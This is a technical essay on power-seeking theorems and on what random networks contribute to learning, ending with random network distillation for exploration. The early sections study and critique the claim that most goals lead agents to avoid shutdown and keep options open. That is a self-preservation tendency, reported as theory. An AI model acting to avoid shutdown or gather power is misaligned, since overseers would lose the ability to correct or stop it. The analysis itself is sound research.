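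Someone who knows the utility of every conceivable history may still learn about the environment from a single plan, because the environment determines which of those histories can happen. But the tendency across goals, which an observer could have seen without knowing any of the goals, disappears.

Having more options in one direction doesn't always make random goals favor that direction. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives an example with three prizes. Going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of winning prizes 1, 2 and 3. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first lower lottery is a copy of the upper one with prizes 1 and 2 exchanged, and the second is an extra option. But an agent that prefers prize 1 to prize 2 will still go up, and an agent with the opposite preference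 would go down even without the second lottery, so random goals are split evenly between the two directions.

### The connection with "no free lunch"

A well-known result about search algorithms also depends on giving every possibility its own independent value. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, consider an algorithm that looks for a low-cost point in a finite set. It learns the cost of one point at a time and may use everything it has seen so far to choose the next. They proved that all such algorithms perform equally well when one averages over every possible assignment of costs to points. In symbols, for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

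Σ P(costs seen | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(costs seen | f, m, a₂)

where the sum runs over all cost functions f, and m is the number of different points the algorithm has examined.

An example with three points, each with a cost of 0 or 1, shows why. Of the eight possible cost functions, four give a cost of 0 to the first point an algorithm examines and four give it a cost of 1. Exactly half of the functions that match the result then give a cost of 0 to the next point, whichever one the algorithm picks. After two points, every algorithm has therefore found each of the four possible pairs of costs under exactly two functions. A method that moves towards higher costs does as well on average as one that moves towards lower costs.

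Averaging over all cost functions is the same as drawing each point's cost independently and uniformly from the possible values, so the costs seen so far don't help predict the rest. Random utilities over action-observation histories lack structure in the same way. The two results concern different problems, though, because Wolpert and Macready's algorithms do not know the costs in advance, while the agent with the screen knows its utilities and plans perfectly.

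Wolpert and Macready show that an algorithm's average performance depends on how well it matches the distribution of problems it faces. Real problems are not spread evenly over all possible cost functions, so search can still be useful. In the power-seeking theorems, the goals are symmetric, and the asymmetry comes instead from the environment, which allows some actions to lead to more outcomes than others.

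### How the goals are drawn

The 16/17 figure assumes that all 17 endings are equally likely to be the favourite. One alternative is to give simpler goals more weight. A standard way to do this is to halve a goal's weight for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it.

A reader asked whether such a weighting would overturn Turner's results. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the power-seeking theorems, initially thought it would change only the numbers. He argued that for each goal that favours shutdown, there are N only slightly more complex goals that favour survival, because a program can compute the original goal and then swap some of its utilities.

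A critic pointed out that the program would also have to specify which of the N swaps to make. This takes about log₂ N bits, which divides each goal's weight by N and cancels the benefit of having N such goals. Shah accepted the correction but still expected goals that favour survival to be at worst a little less probable. The critic replied that the program would have to contain a description of the environment to find the right swap. That description could take more than 100 bits even for a simple environment, and each bit halves the weight again. Shah then retracted the claim.

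The exchange removed an argument for the survival tendency under simplicity weighting, but it didn't show that the tendency fails. Turner separately defended the twitching result by arguing that a short program can assign a utility of 1 to taking any given action at a particular time, so simplicity doesn't favor any action by much.

The choice of distribution can greatly change how likely a goal is. If no valid program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. If the goal of being shut down takes 10 bits to specify, it therefore has at least 1/1,024 of the total weight, however many other endings there are. If one instead chose a single ending uniformly at random as the goal, the chance of picking shutdown would be about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ for a screen with 10,000 pixels.

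Tarsney proves a more general limit. He calls a utility function randomly generated if its distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never gives every outcome the same utility. Under these conditions, an agent is more likely than not to choose an option that offers every lottery the alternative does, plus new ones. But for some pairs of options, which one the agent is more likely to choose depends on the distribution. For example, suppose there are ten outcomes. Option A lets the agent eliminate one and gives an equal chance of each of the other nine. Option B lets the agent pick one outcome to be three times as likely as each of the others.

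An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for nine outcomes and 0 for the tenth, gets 1 from option A and 11/12 from option B. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for just one outcome, gets 1/9 from option A and 1/4 from option B. A distribution can satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions and still produce almost entirely one kind of agent or the other, so we can't predict which option random agents will tend to choose without knowing more about how their goals arise.

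Tarsney still finds some truth in the claim that agents with very different goals will seek power. The prediction is strongest if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. If even the most powerful agents have to compete and make trade-offs, the claim may be little help in predicting what an agent will do.

### Criticism of the power-seeking theorems

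Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the counts depend on how someone divides the world into states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. It may instead be wrong because an agent would regard the states of Dreamland as much the same, but then counting states was never a good guide to the agent's behaviour.

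The screen example has the same weakness. Suppose the agent could choose among 16 versions of the frozen screen that differ only in some trivial detail. If each version's utility were drawn independently, freezing would be optimal for half of all goals. If all 16 versions always had the same utility, freezing would be optimal for only 1/17 of goals. The result therefore depends both on what the environment lets the agent reach and on which differences whoever draws the random goals chooses to count.

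Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting possible rewards. Most reassignments of an agent's rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but he argues that this is no evidence that the agent could easily have ended up with any of those rewards. He compares the agent to a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most reassignments of this person's values would favour one of the many worse things they could do to her, but that does not make the person more likely to turn criminal. Similarly, training makes some goals far more likely than others.

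Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that the theorems do not show that agents would disempower humanity. An agent may value keeping its options open, but not enough to do that, and power in the theorems' sense is compatible with wanting to help people.

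These objections are strongest against using the theorems to predict what trained AI systems will do, and they don't invalidate the mathematics. Once we fix how the environment is divided into states and how goals are drawn, the pattern in the optimal plans does come from the environment's transitions.

### From optimal plans to trained agents

In 2023, Turner called the analysis of utilities over histories "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner argued that reward functions are not goals and that real policies are not optimal. Training usually uses reward to adjust a network's weights, and the trained network does not necessarily try to obtain reward.

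Turner considered the 2022 work with Tadepalli more realistic. It replaces optimal planning with a property called retargetability. A decision-making procedure has some adjustable setting, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if any setting that leads to the first set can be rearranged to lead to the second.

Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in death, a cherry or an apple. If a setting makes the agent choose death, swapping the roles of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping death and the apple makes it choose the apple. Each setting that leads to death therefore has two different partners that lead to survival, so the agent survives under at least twice as many settings as it dies under. More generally, if each setting that leads to death has n such partners, the ratio is at least n to 1. The proof applies even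 to an agent that chooses badly, as long as it is retargetable, meaning that changing the setting redirects its choice in this way. An agent that makes the same choice under every setting is not retargetable.

A learning agent's retargetability depends on what the agent discovers. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room. Rearranging the rewards for items can't make it leave, so the tendency to leave is absent even though there is far more to see outside.

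Turner and Tadepalli contrast this with an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. The first room contains a key, and the others contain a sword. If the key has the higher reward, the agent may stay where it is. Swapping the rewards makes it leave to fetch the sword. They speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be easier to redirect in this way, and so more prone to keeping their options open.

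It also matters whether changing a setting directs the agent towards different outcomes or only changes its actions. An agent that picks a random final screen and knows how to reach it will usually leave the first room, because most final screens are outside, but one that presses random buttons probably won't. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions alone as less worrying but also less useful, because people want AI systems they can direct towards different results.

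## What does an untrained network add to a random target?

A frozen random network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, whereas the prizes in the opening maze were independent of one another. The network's architecture therefore adds a built-in measure of similarity to the random target. How useful that measure is depends on whether it suits the inputs.

To find out how similar a kind of network makes two inputs x and x′, one can draw its weights many times and average the product of the two outputs:

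K(x, x′) = E[f(x) f(x′)]

If the outputs average to zero over the weight draws, K is their covariance. It is called the network's kernel. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and independent Gaussian weights. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle θ (in radians), and with outputs scaled to have variance 1, the kernel is

K = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π

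Two inputs 10 degrees apart have a kernel value of 0.985, so their outputs typically differ by about 0.17. In a lookup table of independent random numbers with the same variance, any two entries typically differ by 1.41.

When a random network supplies an agent's rewards, its kernel is the reward covariance Σ in Lyle and Rowland's formula. If matching states in the two rooms of the earlier four-state example give the network the same input, they get equal rewards, and the values don't distinguish the rooms. Painting the rooms different colours can make the values differ even where nothing in the transitions accounts for the difference.

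### Random features and kernels

One can also design random features to match a given kernel. Kernel methods make predictions from the similarities between pairs of examples, which is slow when there are many examples. Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), replaced the pairwise comparisons with a short list of random features for each example.

Their first method draws a random direction ω and records cos(ω·x) and sin(ω·x) for each input x. For two inputs, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives cos(ω·(x − x′)), which depends only on the difference between the inputs. Averaging over many directions gives a kernel determined by the distribution of ω. With D directions, the chance that the estimate for a given pair is off by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−Dε²/2). For 1,000 directions and an error of 0.1, this bound is about 1.3%.

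The second method lays randomly shifted grids over the inputs and records which box each input falls in, so similar inputs often share a box. On a dataset of 522,000 examples of forest cover, a linear model trained on these features had an error rate of 2.2% after 25 minutes. An exact kernel method had the same error rate but took 44 hours. With the cosine features, the error rate was 11.6%, even with 5,000 random directions. Both sets of features were random and the linear models were trained on the same labels, so the difference in error came from the architecture of the features. Rahimi and Recht attribute it to the grids keeping close neighbours together, which suits tasks that require memorising many local details.

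### Random filters as image features

Convolutional networks, a common design for images, apply the same small filter at every position. Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) studied convolutional networks with random filters in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Each pooling unit in these networks adds up the squares of a filter's responses at neighbouring positions.

They proved that regular stripes produce the strongest response in such a unit, even if its filter looks like noise. (The proof assumes that the filter wraps around the edges, but without wrapping the stripes are still nearly optimal for large inputs.) Any filter is a sum of stripe patterns of different frequencies. Convolution multiplies each frequency in the image by its strength in the filter, and squaring favours the strongest, so for a fixed total intensity the response is largest when the image contains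 only that frequency. Shifting the stripes sideways doesn't change the response. The unit therefore responds selectively to a frequency and tolerates small movements, both of which help in recognising objects.

On NORB, a set of photographs of toys, a linear classifier trained on the outputs of random filters reached 95.2% accuracy, compared with 94.4% for a trained convolutional network and 97.2% for the best trained method. Training mattered more on greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, where the best random network reached 53.2% and the best trained one reached 59.5%.

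To isolate the effect of convolution, Saxe and colleagues used a different random filter at each position. Average accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on NORB and 1.5 points on CIFAR-10. But a classifier using raw CIFAR-10 pixels reached only 28.2% accuracy, so most of the random networks' advantage over raw pixels must come from other parts of the design, such as local filters, squaring and pooling. Architectures that did well with random weights also tended to do well after training. On both datasets, the three architectures that scored highest with random weights included the one that scored highest after training.

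There is weaker support for the claim that random filters resemble the brain's visual system better than trained ones do. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks with brain scans of V1, the first area of the cortex to process images. An untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one on images 224 pixels wide. But the trained network had been trained on images only 32 pixels wide, and at that size the scores were nearly equal, at 0.045 for the untrained network and 0.046 for the trained one.

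A later paper, *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (Leutenegger, 2026), found that in two datasets a linear model predicted brain responses better from the trained network's features than from the untrained network's. The untrained network could still lead when the networks were compared on which images produce similar responses. That lead came from the overall strength of the response to each image, which in V1 tracks contrast. Removing this factor changed the lead from 0.116 to −0.009 in one dataset. Under the linear model, a simple measure of luminance and contrast predicted brain responses better than every network.

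### Restoring a picture with an untrained network

The architecture of the network that does the copying matters too. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used a convolutional network with random starting weights to repair a damaged picture, without training it on any other pictures. The network receives a fixed array of noise, z, and outputs an image. Gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to bring the output closer to the damaged picture x₀:

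minimise ‖f_θ(z) − x₀‖²

The network has about two million weights and can eventually reproduce almost any picture, including any damage. But it fits the main shapes first, so stopping early gives a cleaner image. With a badly compressed picture, the network had reproduced most of the content after 2,400 steps, and the compression errors as well after 50,000. Missing pixels were filled in by measuring the error only on the pixels that remained.

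Such repairs are usually scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where higher is better. On nine noisy colour pictures, the untrained network scored 31.00 when Ulyanov and colleagues averaged the results of two runs. Two well-known methods that also need no training scored 31.42 and 30.26. When enlarging pictures fourfold, the untrained network scored 29.90 on one standard set, compared with 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on many pictures.

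The architecture helps the network fit an image only when neighbouring pixels are related. Ulyanov and colleagues had the network reproduce a natural picture, the same picture with added noise, the same picture with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The network fitted the first two much faster than the last two. The shuffled picture had exactly the same pixel values as the original, so the delay came from their arrangement.

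Other architectures have no such assumption built in. In a fully connected network, each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of all the pixels. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, the kernel for two images depends only on their lengths as vectors and the angle between them. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way changes neither, so random targets from such a network have the same statistics as before, although a person could no longer recognise anything in the images. A convolutional network's kernel would change, because its filters would combine pixels from unrelated parts of the scene.

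Researchers still use the method, mostly when clean training images are scarce. According to *Automating Parameter Selection in Deep Image Prior for Fluorescence Microscopy Image Denoising* (2026), Chakrabarty and Maji earlier attributed its success to the way convolutional networks tend to fit low frequencies (gradual changes across the image) before fine detail. Stopping training early then works like a filter that removes the fine detail, including much of the noise.

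The main difficulty is knowing when to stop training. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Self-Referenced Early Stopping Approach for Deep Image Prior*, show that two copies of a picture with independent noise are enough to choose a nearly optimal time to stop, because fitting the noise in one copy doesn't help predict the other. Since a second copy is rarely available, they construct substitutes from the first.

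*Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* (2026) concludes that a network's architecture alone can still guide the reconstruction of medical scans, although large trained models now dominate the field. Starting from pre-trained weights lowered the best score by about 0.6 decibels but made the process smoother and less likely to fit noise. *Net2Net* (2025) combines an untrained network with a pre-trained one to remove noise from real photographs.

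### How simple is a random network?

A random lookup table is almost always complicated. By a counting argument, fewer than one in 1,000 tables of zeros and ones has a description more than ten bits shorter than the table itself. Random networks can produce simple functions far more often, depending on their design.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks and calculated each network's output at every point on a grid. For a network with two inputs, these outputs form a greyscale picture of the function. They measured each function's complexity by the average frequency of the waves needed to build it, and checked the result with two other measures, including how well the outputs compress.

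Nearly all the random ReLU networks produced simple, slowly varying functions, even when they had many layers or large weights. With tanh units, which level off for large positive and negative inputs, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. This is partly because doubling the weights and biases of a ReLU layer only doubles its output, whereas doubling them in a tanh layer makes the transitions between the flat parts steeper.

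Adding more units to each layer made no difference to complexity. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low in all these networks, while multiplying internal signals together raised it. Teney and colleagues also built a network that gives every frequency the same weight. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but the team found it practically useless. A bias toward simple functions is therefore a property of particular architectures, and people have tended to adopt those.

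How much this preference helps depends on the task. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the preference with functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of the 128 seven-bit strings. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions. They drew weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which functions appeared.

With tanh units and small weights, a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit, so these trends nearly cancelled and the network produced simple and complex functions about equally often. When the typical weight was eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more likely than average, but there were so many more complex functions that they made up most of the draws.

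Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on half of the 128 strings and tested them on the rest. For simple target functions, networks that started with large weights made many more errors than those that started with small ones. For very complex targets, both did poorly. A learner that chose at random among all 2⁶⁴ functions consistent with the training data did no better than chance. The probabilities from random weights, combined with how well functions of each complexity fit the data, also accurately predicted which functions gradient descent would find.

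The architecture thus determines how likely a network is to compute a simple function, both before and after training. Whether simple functions are the right ones depends on the data, as it did with the shuffled pixels. A random target's simplicity also affects how easily another network can imitate it on new inputs, which matters for methods that use imitation error to measure novelty.

### Learning from a teacher that knows nothing

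A network that learns to copy a random one can develop much more useful features than those it copies. Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They froze each network's features and trained a linear classifier on them with the correct labels. The classifier reached 1.4% accuracy with the random network's features and 18.8% with those of a second network trained to predict the random network's outputs.

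This result inspired their full method, in which the target network slowly follows the one that is learning. The full method reached 74.3%, so the fixed random target accounts for only a modest part of its performance. The training also used information beyond the photographs and the architecture, because the two networks received versions of each photograph with different random changes to the cropping and colours. Predicting one version's output from the other encourages features that ignore these changes, which people had decided shouldn't matter.

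*Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) removed these alterations, so that teacher and student received the same image. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 39.0% accuracy with raw pixels, 35.5% with a random teacher's features and 46.0% with the student's features. For a second architecture, accuracy was 36.6% with the teacher's features and 52.0% with the student's. This improvement can't have come from the teacher, since its weights never depended on any image.

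Replacing the training images with pure noise removed the gain, while adding more real or realistic images steadily increased it. Students that copied a random teacher on images from a different collection, TinyImageNet, reached 46.1% and 52.5% on CIFAR-10, about the same as those trained on CIFAR-10 itself. The gain therefore depends on the input images, and the students appear to have learned features common to many natural images. Both networks were convolutional, so the scores don't isolate how much the architecture contributed.

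Students did best when their starting weights were almost identical to the teacher's, even though they had hardly any error to correct. These students still moved a considerable distance from the teacher and settled on a different, imperfect copy with better features. Sarnthein and colleagues found that the error rises steeply on one side of the teacher and gently on the other, but could not explain why this shape appears only near the teacher. A student with unrelated starting weights also improved on its teacher, but by less.

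### Why random labels leave a trace of the images

Random labels lack even the smoothness of a random teacher, because two nearly identical images can have different labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained networks on randomly labelled photographs, then trained them again on new photographs. In many settings, the second round of training was faster than training from fresh random weights, even when the new photographs had correct labels.

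They traced part of this effect to the first layer. Images vary more in some directions than in others. In small patches of a photograph, for example, overall brightness varies far more than fine checkerboard patterns do. The principal directions are perpendicular directions along which the variations are uncorrelated, and one can calculate them from the images' covariance matrix. Maennel and colleagues proved that, averaged over training runs, the first-layer weights are also uncorrelated along these directions. They call this alignment. The proof assumes inputs that follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and starting weights that have no preferred direction. It rests on a symmetry:

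1. A first-layer unit responds only to the inner product of its weights and the input. Reversing the sign of both along one principal direction leaves this product unchanged, along with everything the later layers compute from it.
2. Gradient descent then makes the same changes as before, except that the changes to the first-layer weights are also reversed along that direction. A mirrored start with mirrored inputs therefore ends with mirrored weights.
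3. The mirrored inputs and starting weights are exactly as likely as the originals. Because the labels are random, they are also just as likely to accompany the mirrored inputs.
4. Any set of trained first-layer weights is therefore as likely as its mirror image. If a and b are a unit's weights along two principal directions, reversing b gives E[ab] = −E[ab], so E[ab] must be 0.

The third step can fail with correct labels, because a mirrored image might belong to a different category. Maennel and colleagues still measured close alignment on CIFAR-10 with both correct and random labels. They suggest that small patches of an image are nearly independent of its category.

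Alignment alone doesn't show that a network has learned anything, because starting weights with no preferred direction are already uncorrelated along any set of perpendicular directions, including the inputs' principal directions. Training changes how much the weights vary along each of these principal directions. In the experiments, the weights generally varied most along directions in which the inputs varied moderately, and less where the inputs varied very little or a great deal. Maennel and colleagues think that larger input variations speed up learning until they begin to drown out the rest of the signal, but they don't prove this.

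To test whether this pattern explains the faster training, they discarded the trained filters and drew new ones at random with the same covariance. In a small network, this reproduced almost all of the benefit. They then left out the random labels and calculated filters from the principal directions of the images, layer by layer. After 100 training steps with correct labels, test accuracy was 40% with three such layers and 31% with ordinary random weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%. The calculated filters did as well as layers taken from a network trained on random labels, so the useful information came from the images.

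Training on random labels can also slow down training on a later task. In some settings, the later layers specialised so much in memorising the labels that many units stopped responding when the new task began. Wider networks were less affected because enough working units remained.

The architecture still determines which statistics of the images the weights can reflect. Applying the same pixel shuffle to every image loses nothing for a fully connected first layer, because the same symmetry argument implies that its trained weights are shuffled in the same way. A convolutional layer, however, depends on the covariance within small patches. Shuffling fills those patches with pixels from distant parts of the image, which removes most of the local structure that the layer's filters could have reflected.

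## What does the error in imitating a random network measure?

When a network learns to imitate a frozen random network, its remaining error on an input measures how much that input differs from its training inputs. The networks' kernels determine what counts as different. Random network distillation (RND) uses this error as a reward for exploring.

### The algorithm

Let f be the frozen target network and f̂ the predictor. Both convert an observation into a list of numbers. Burda and colleagues train an agent on video games as follows:

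1. The agent takes random actions for a short time, which gives a first estimate of each pixel's mean and standard deviation.
2. The agent then plays 128 steps in each of 128 parallel copies of the game. The program normalises each new observation s by subtracting the running mean, dividing by the running standard deviation and clipping the result to between −5 and 5.
3. Both networks process the normalised observation. The agent's bonus is the squared distance between their outputs, ‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖².
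4. The program divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of their discounted sums, because their raw size varies greatly between games and over time.
5. The policy trains on the game's own reward plus the bonus. The predictor trains on a random quarter of the same observations to reduce its error, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

The environment affects the bonus through the observations that the predictor trains on.

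To test whether the error tracks familiarity, Burda and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images fixed. The zeros stood for states an agent has visited many times, and the other digit for states it has rarely visited. The more examples of the other digit the predictor trained on, the lower its error was on new images of that digit.

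They then tried RND on six Atari games in which rewards are hard to find. These were the average final scores in 2018:

| Game | RND | No bonus | Bonus for errors in predicting the next state | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
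| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

*Montezuma's Revenge* attracted the most attention. No earlier method had beaten the average human score without either demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even agents that received only the bonus, and none of the game's rewards, consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level. One of them found 21. (How much of this success is due to novelty is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

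The agent's behaviour also showed that unfamiliar states are not always useful. After collecting all the rewards it could reliably get, the agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous states stayed rare in its experience because they are hard to reach. The bonus was also too weak to make the agent plan far ahead. Finishing the level requires saving two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on nearer ones, which the agent rarely did.

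### Coin tosses and television static

An older kind of bonus rewards an agent for errors in predicting the next state from the current state and action. If the outcome depends on a coin toss, training cannot eliminate the error. Suppose heads and tails lead to states that the network represents as a and b. The best prediction is halfway between them, and its squared error is always a quarter of the squared distance from a to b. An agent that seeks such errors may therefore keep tossing the coin, or sit in front of a television showing static. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

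In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent with the next-state bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game was set up to repeat the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, so an agent near the edge of one room couldn't predict whether its next step would take it into the other.

RND avoids the coin-toss problem because the predictor receives the new observation itself. Heads and tails are two different pictures, each with one correct output, and the predictor can learn both. Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too few similar training examples, random outcomes, a predictor that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. RND rules out the second and third because its target is deterministic and has an architecture that the predictor can reproduce.

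Static on a screen is harder for the predictor than a coin toss because every frame is new. The target still has one correct output for each frame, but the predictor may never have trained on a similar frame. Whether its error falls depends on how well it generalises from old static to new static, which in turn depends on the kernels.

### What training on one input does to another

A gradient step on one input also changes a network's output on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures how much:

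Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists how fast the output for x changes as each weight changes. If Θ(x, x′) is large, correcting an error on x′ has a large effect on the output for x. The kernel K in the previous section instead describes how similar a random network's outputs for two inputs are before training.

In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the starting weights and changes during training. As the layers become infinitely wide, it approaches a fixed function that stays the same throughout, and the result of training has an exact formula. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, applied this to RND. Let ε₀ be the predictor's output minus the target's before training, and let X be the set of training inputs. After training, the error is

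ε(x) = ε₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ ε₀(X)

The second term is the change at x from removing the errors on the training inputs. If x is a training input, the two terms cancel and the error is zero.

The simplest case has one training input, x₁. Suppose the outputs of both networks start with variance 1 and the similarity between x and x₁ is K(x, x₁) = ρ. Suppose also that Θ equals K, as it does when gradient descent adjusts only the last layer. Then

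ε(x) = ε₀(x) − ρ ε₀(x₁)

Each initial error is the difference between two independent outputs, so it has variance 2, and the initial errors at x and x₁ have covariance 2ρ. The expected squared error after training is therefore

2 − 4ρ² + 2ρ² = 2(1 − ρ²)

The expected squared error is 0.38 for an input with similarity 0.9 and 1.98 for one with similarity 0.1. With the one-layer ReLU kernel from the previous section, the error is 0.06 for an input 10 degrees from x₁ and 1.80 for one at right angles to it. The error measures novelty in the sense of dissimilarity to the training data under the network's kernel.

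Once training has finished, adding a second copy of x₁ to the data does not change the error, so the error is not a count of visits. If it falls a little with each visit to the same state, that is because the predictor is still learning.

An input can also have a low error without being very close to any training input. Suppose x has similarity 0.9 to each of two training inputs, which have similarity 0.7 to each other. The same formula gives an expected squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.38 if the predictor had trained on only one of them, because the predictor can interpolate between the two.

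### Ensembles and Bayesian inference

A common way to estimate a network's uncertainty is to train a deep ensemble, which is several copies of the network with different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions vary. The predictions tend to be similar near the training data and differ elsewhere.

Zanger and colleagues proved that RND gives the same information in the infinite-width limit. If the target and predictor each have k outputs, half the mean squared error over those outputs has the same distribution as the variance among k + 1 separately trained networks with the same architecture. The error is halved because each RND error involves two random networks, the target and the untrained predictor, while each ensemble member involves only one. In the example with one training input, the expected ensemble variance is 0.19 at similarity 0.9 and 0.99 at similarity 0.1.

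In this limit, the variance of the ensemble depends on which inputs are in the training data but not on their labels. Random outputs therefore work as well as real labels for measuring uncertainty about a task, even though they are unrelated to it.

The match is between distributions, so any one RND network can still give a high or low estimate by chance. With k outputs, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(2/k) times its mean, which is 18% for 64 outputs and 6% for 512. The same rule applied earlier, with k as the number of random rewards.

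Bayesian inference is a more principled way to measure uncertainty. It starts with a probability distribution over functions, called the prior, and updates it on the data to get the posterior. Ordinary RND doesn't generally match the posterior, because its initial errors follow one kernel (K) and its training follows another (Θ). Zanger and colleagues closed this gap by building a special target. Θ is a sum of contributions from the network's layers, and the last layer's contribution equals K, which the predictor's random starting outputs already supply. The target has to supply the rest:

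1. Compute the gradient of the untrained predictor's output with respect to every weight outside the last layer.
2. Draw a random number for each of those weights.
3. Use the inner product of the gradient and the random numbers as the target's output.

The initial errors now have covariance Θ, and after training their variance at x is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

This equals the posterior variance, with no factor of one half, of an infinitely wide network whose prior has kernel Θ, assuming labels without noise. Each output's error is also a random draw from that posterior, once the posterior is shifted to have mean zero. Adding this error to the best prediction for a real task gives one plausible answer, and different outputs give independent answers.

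In the earlier paper *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks*, Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues showed that uncertainty estimates from fitting random functions never fall below those of a hypothetical Bayesian method and shrink to zero with more data. This doesn't guarantee a high estimate for a strange input, because the Bayesian method will assign low uncertainty to two very different pictures if its prior makes them look alike.

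### Could the predictor become too good?

A copy of the target network would predict its output perfectly, and a powerful enough training method might find one. The error would then be zero everywhere and would carry no information about novelty. Burda and colleagues answered this objection with the digit experiment, in which ordinary gradient descent did not find such a copy. The infinite-width theory supports their answer. In the example with one training input, the expected squared error at similarity 0.9 stays at 0.38 however long training continues.

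A partial version of the problem does occur. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points arranged in a ring. The predictor had low errors on the ring, as it should, but also in the empty space inside it. The two sets of errors overlapped, so the score couldn't distinguish the empty space from the data. The empty space has data on every side, like the input between two training inputs above.

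Jeong and colleagues trace this to the relationship between the target's kernel and the predictor's. Take a single training input again, with a predictor whose outputs start at zero. Let ρₜ be the similarity of x to the training input under the target's kernel, and let ρₚ be the similarity under the predictor's. The predictor's guess at x is ρₚ times the target's output at x₁, so the expected squared error is

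1 − 2ρₚρₜ + ρₚ²

If both similarities are 0.9, the error is 0.19. If the target varies more quickly, so that ρₜ is 0.66, the error rises to 0.62. But if the target varies too quickly, an input near the training input can look more novel than an unrelated one. For example, if the target is a lookup table of unrelated random numbers, ρₜ is 0, and the error is 1.81 for an input that the predictor's kernel places near the training input but only 1 for an unrelated input. A useful target therefore has to be smooth enough for the predictor to copy near the data, but not so smooth that the copy remains accurate far away.

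In standard RND, the two networks usually have the same architecture, so the target consists mostly of patterns that the predictor learns easily. Jeong and colleagues replace this target with random waves, cos(ω·x + b), much like the first method of Rahimi and Recht. A bandwidth setting controls how quickly the similarity of two inputs falls with distance.

They tested this on agents that learn to control simulated robots from stored data alone. Here the RND error serves as a penalty that discourages actions the data don't cover. Over 18 datasets, the average score was 87.8 with random waves, 82.5 with standard RND and 85.9 with a variant that uses several random target networks. They tuned the bandwidth separately for each dataset, though a list of three values based on the typical distance between data points did about as well on the 17 datasets where they tried it.

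Bandwidth also determines how much harm noise does. Suppose an agent observes the same state twice, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of q dimensions. If the bandwidth is α, the average similarity between the two observations under the target's kernel is

(1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2)

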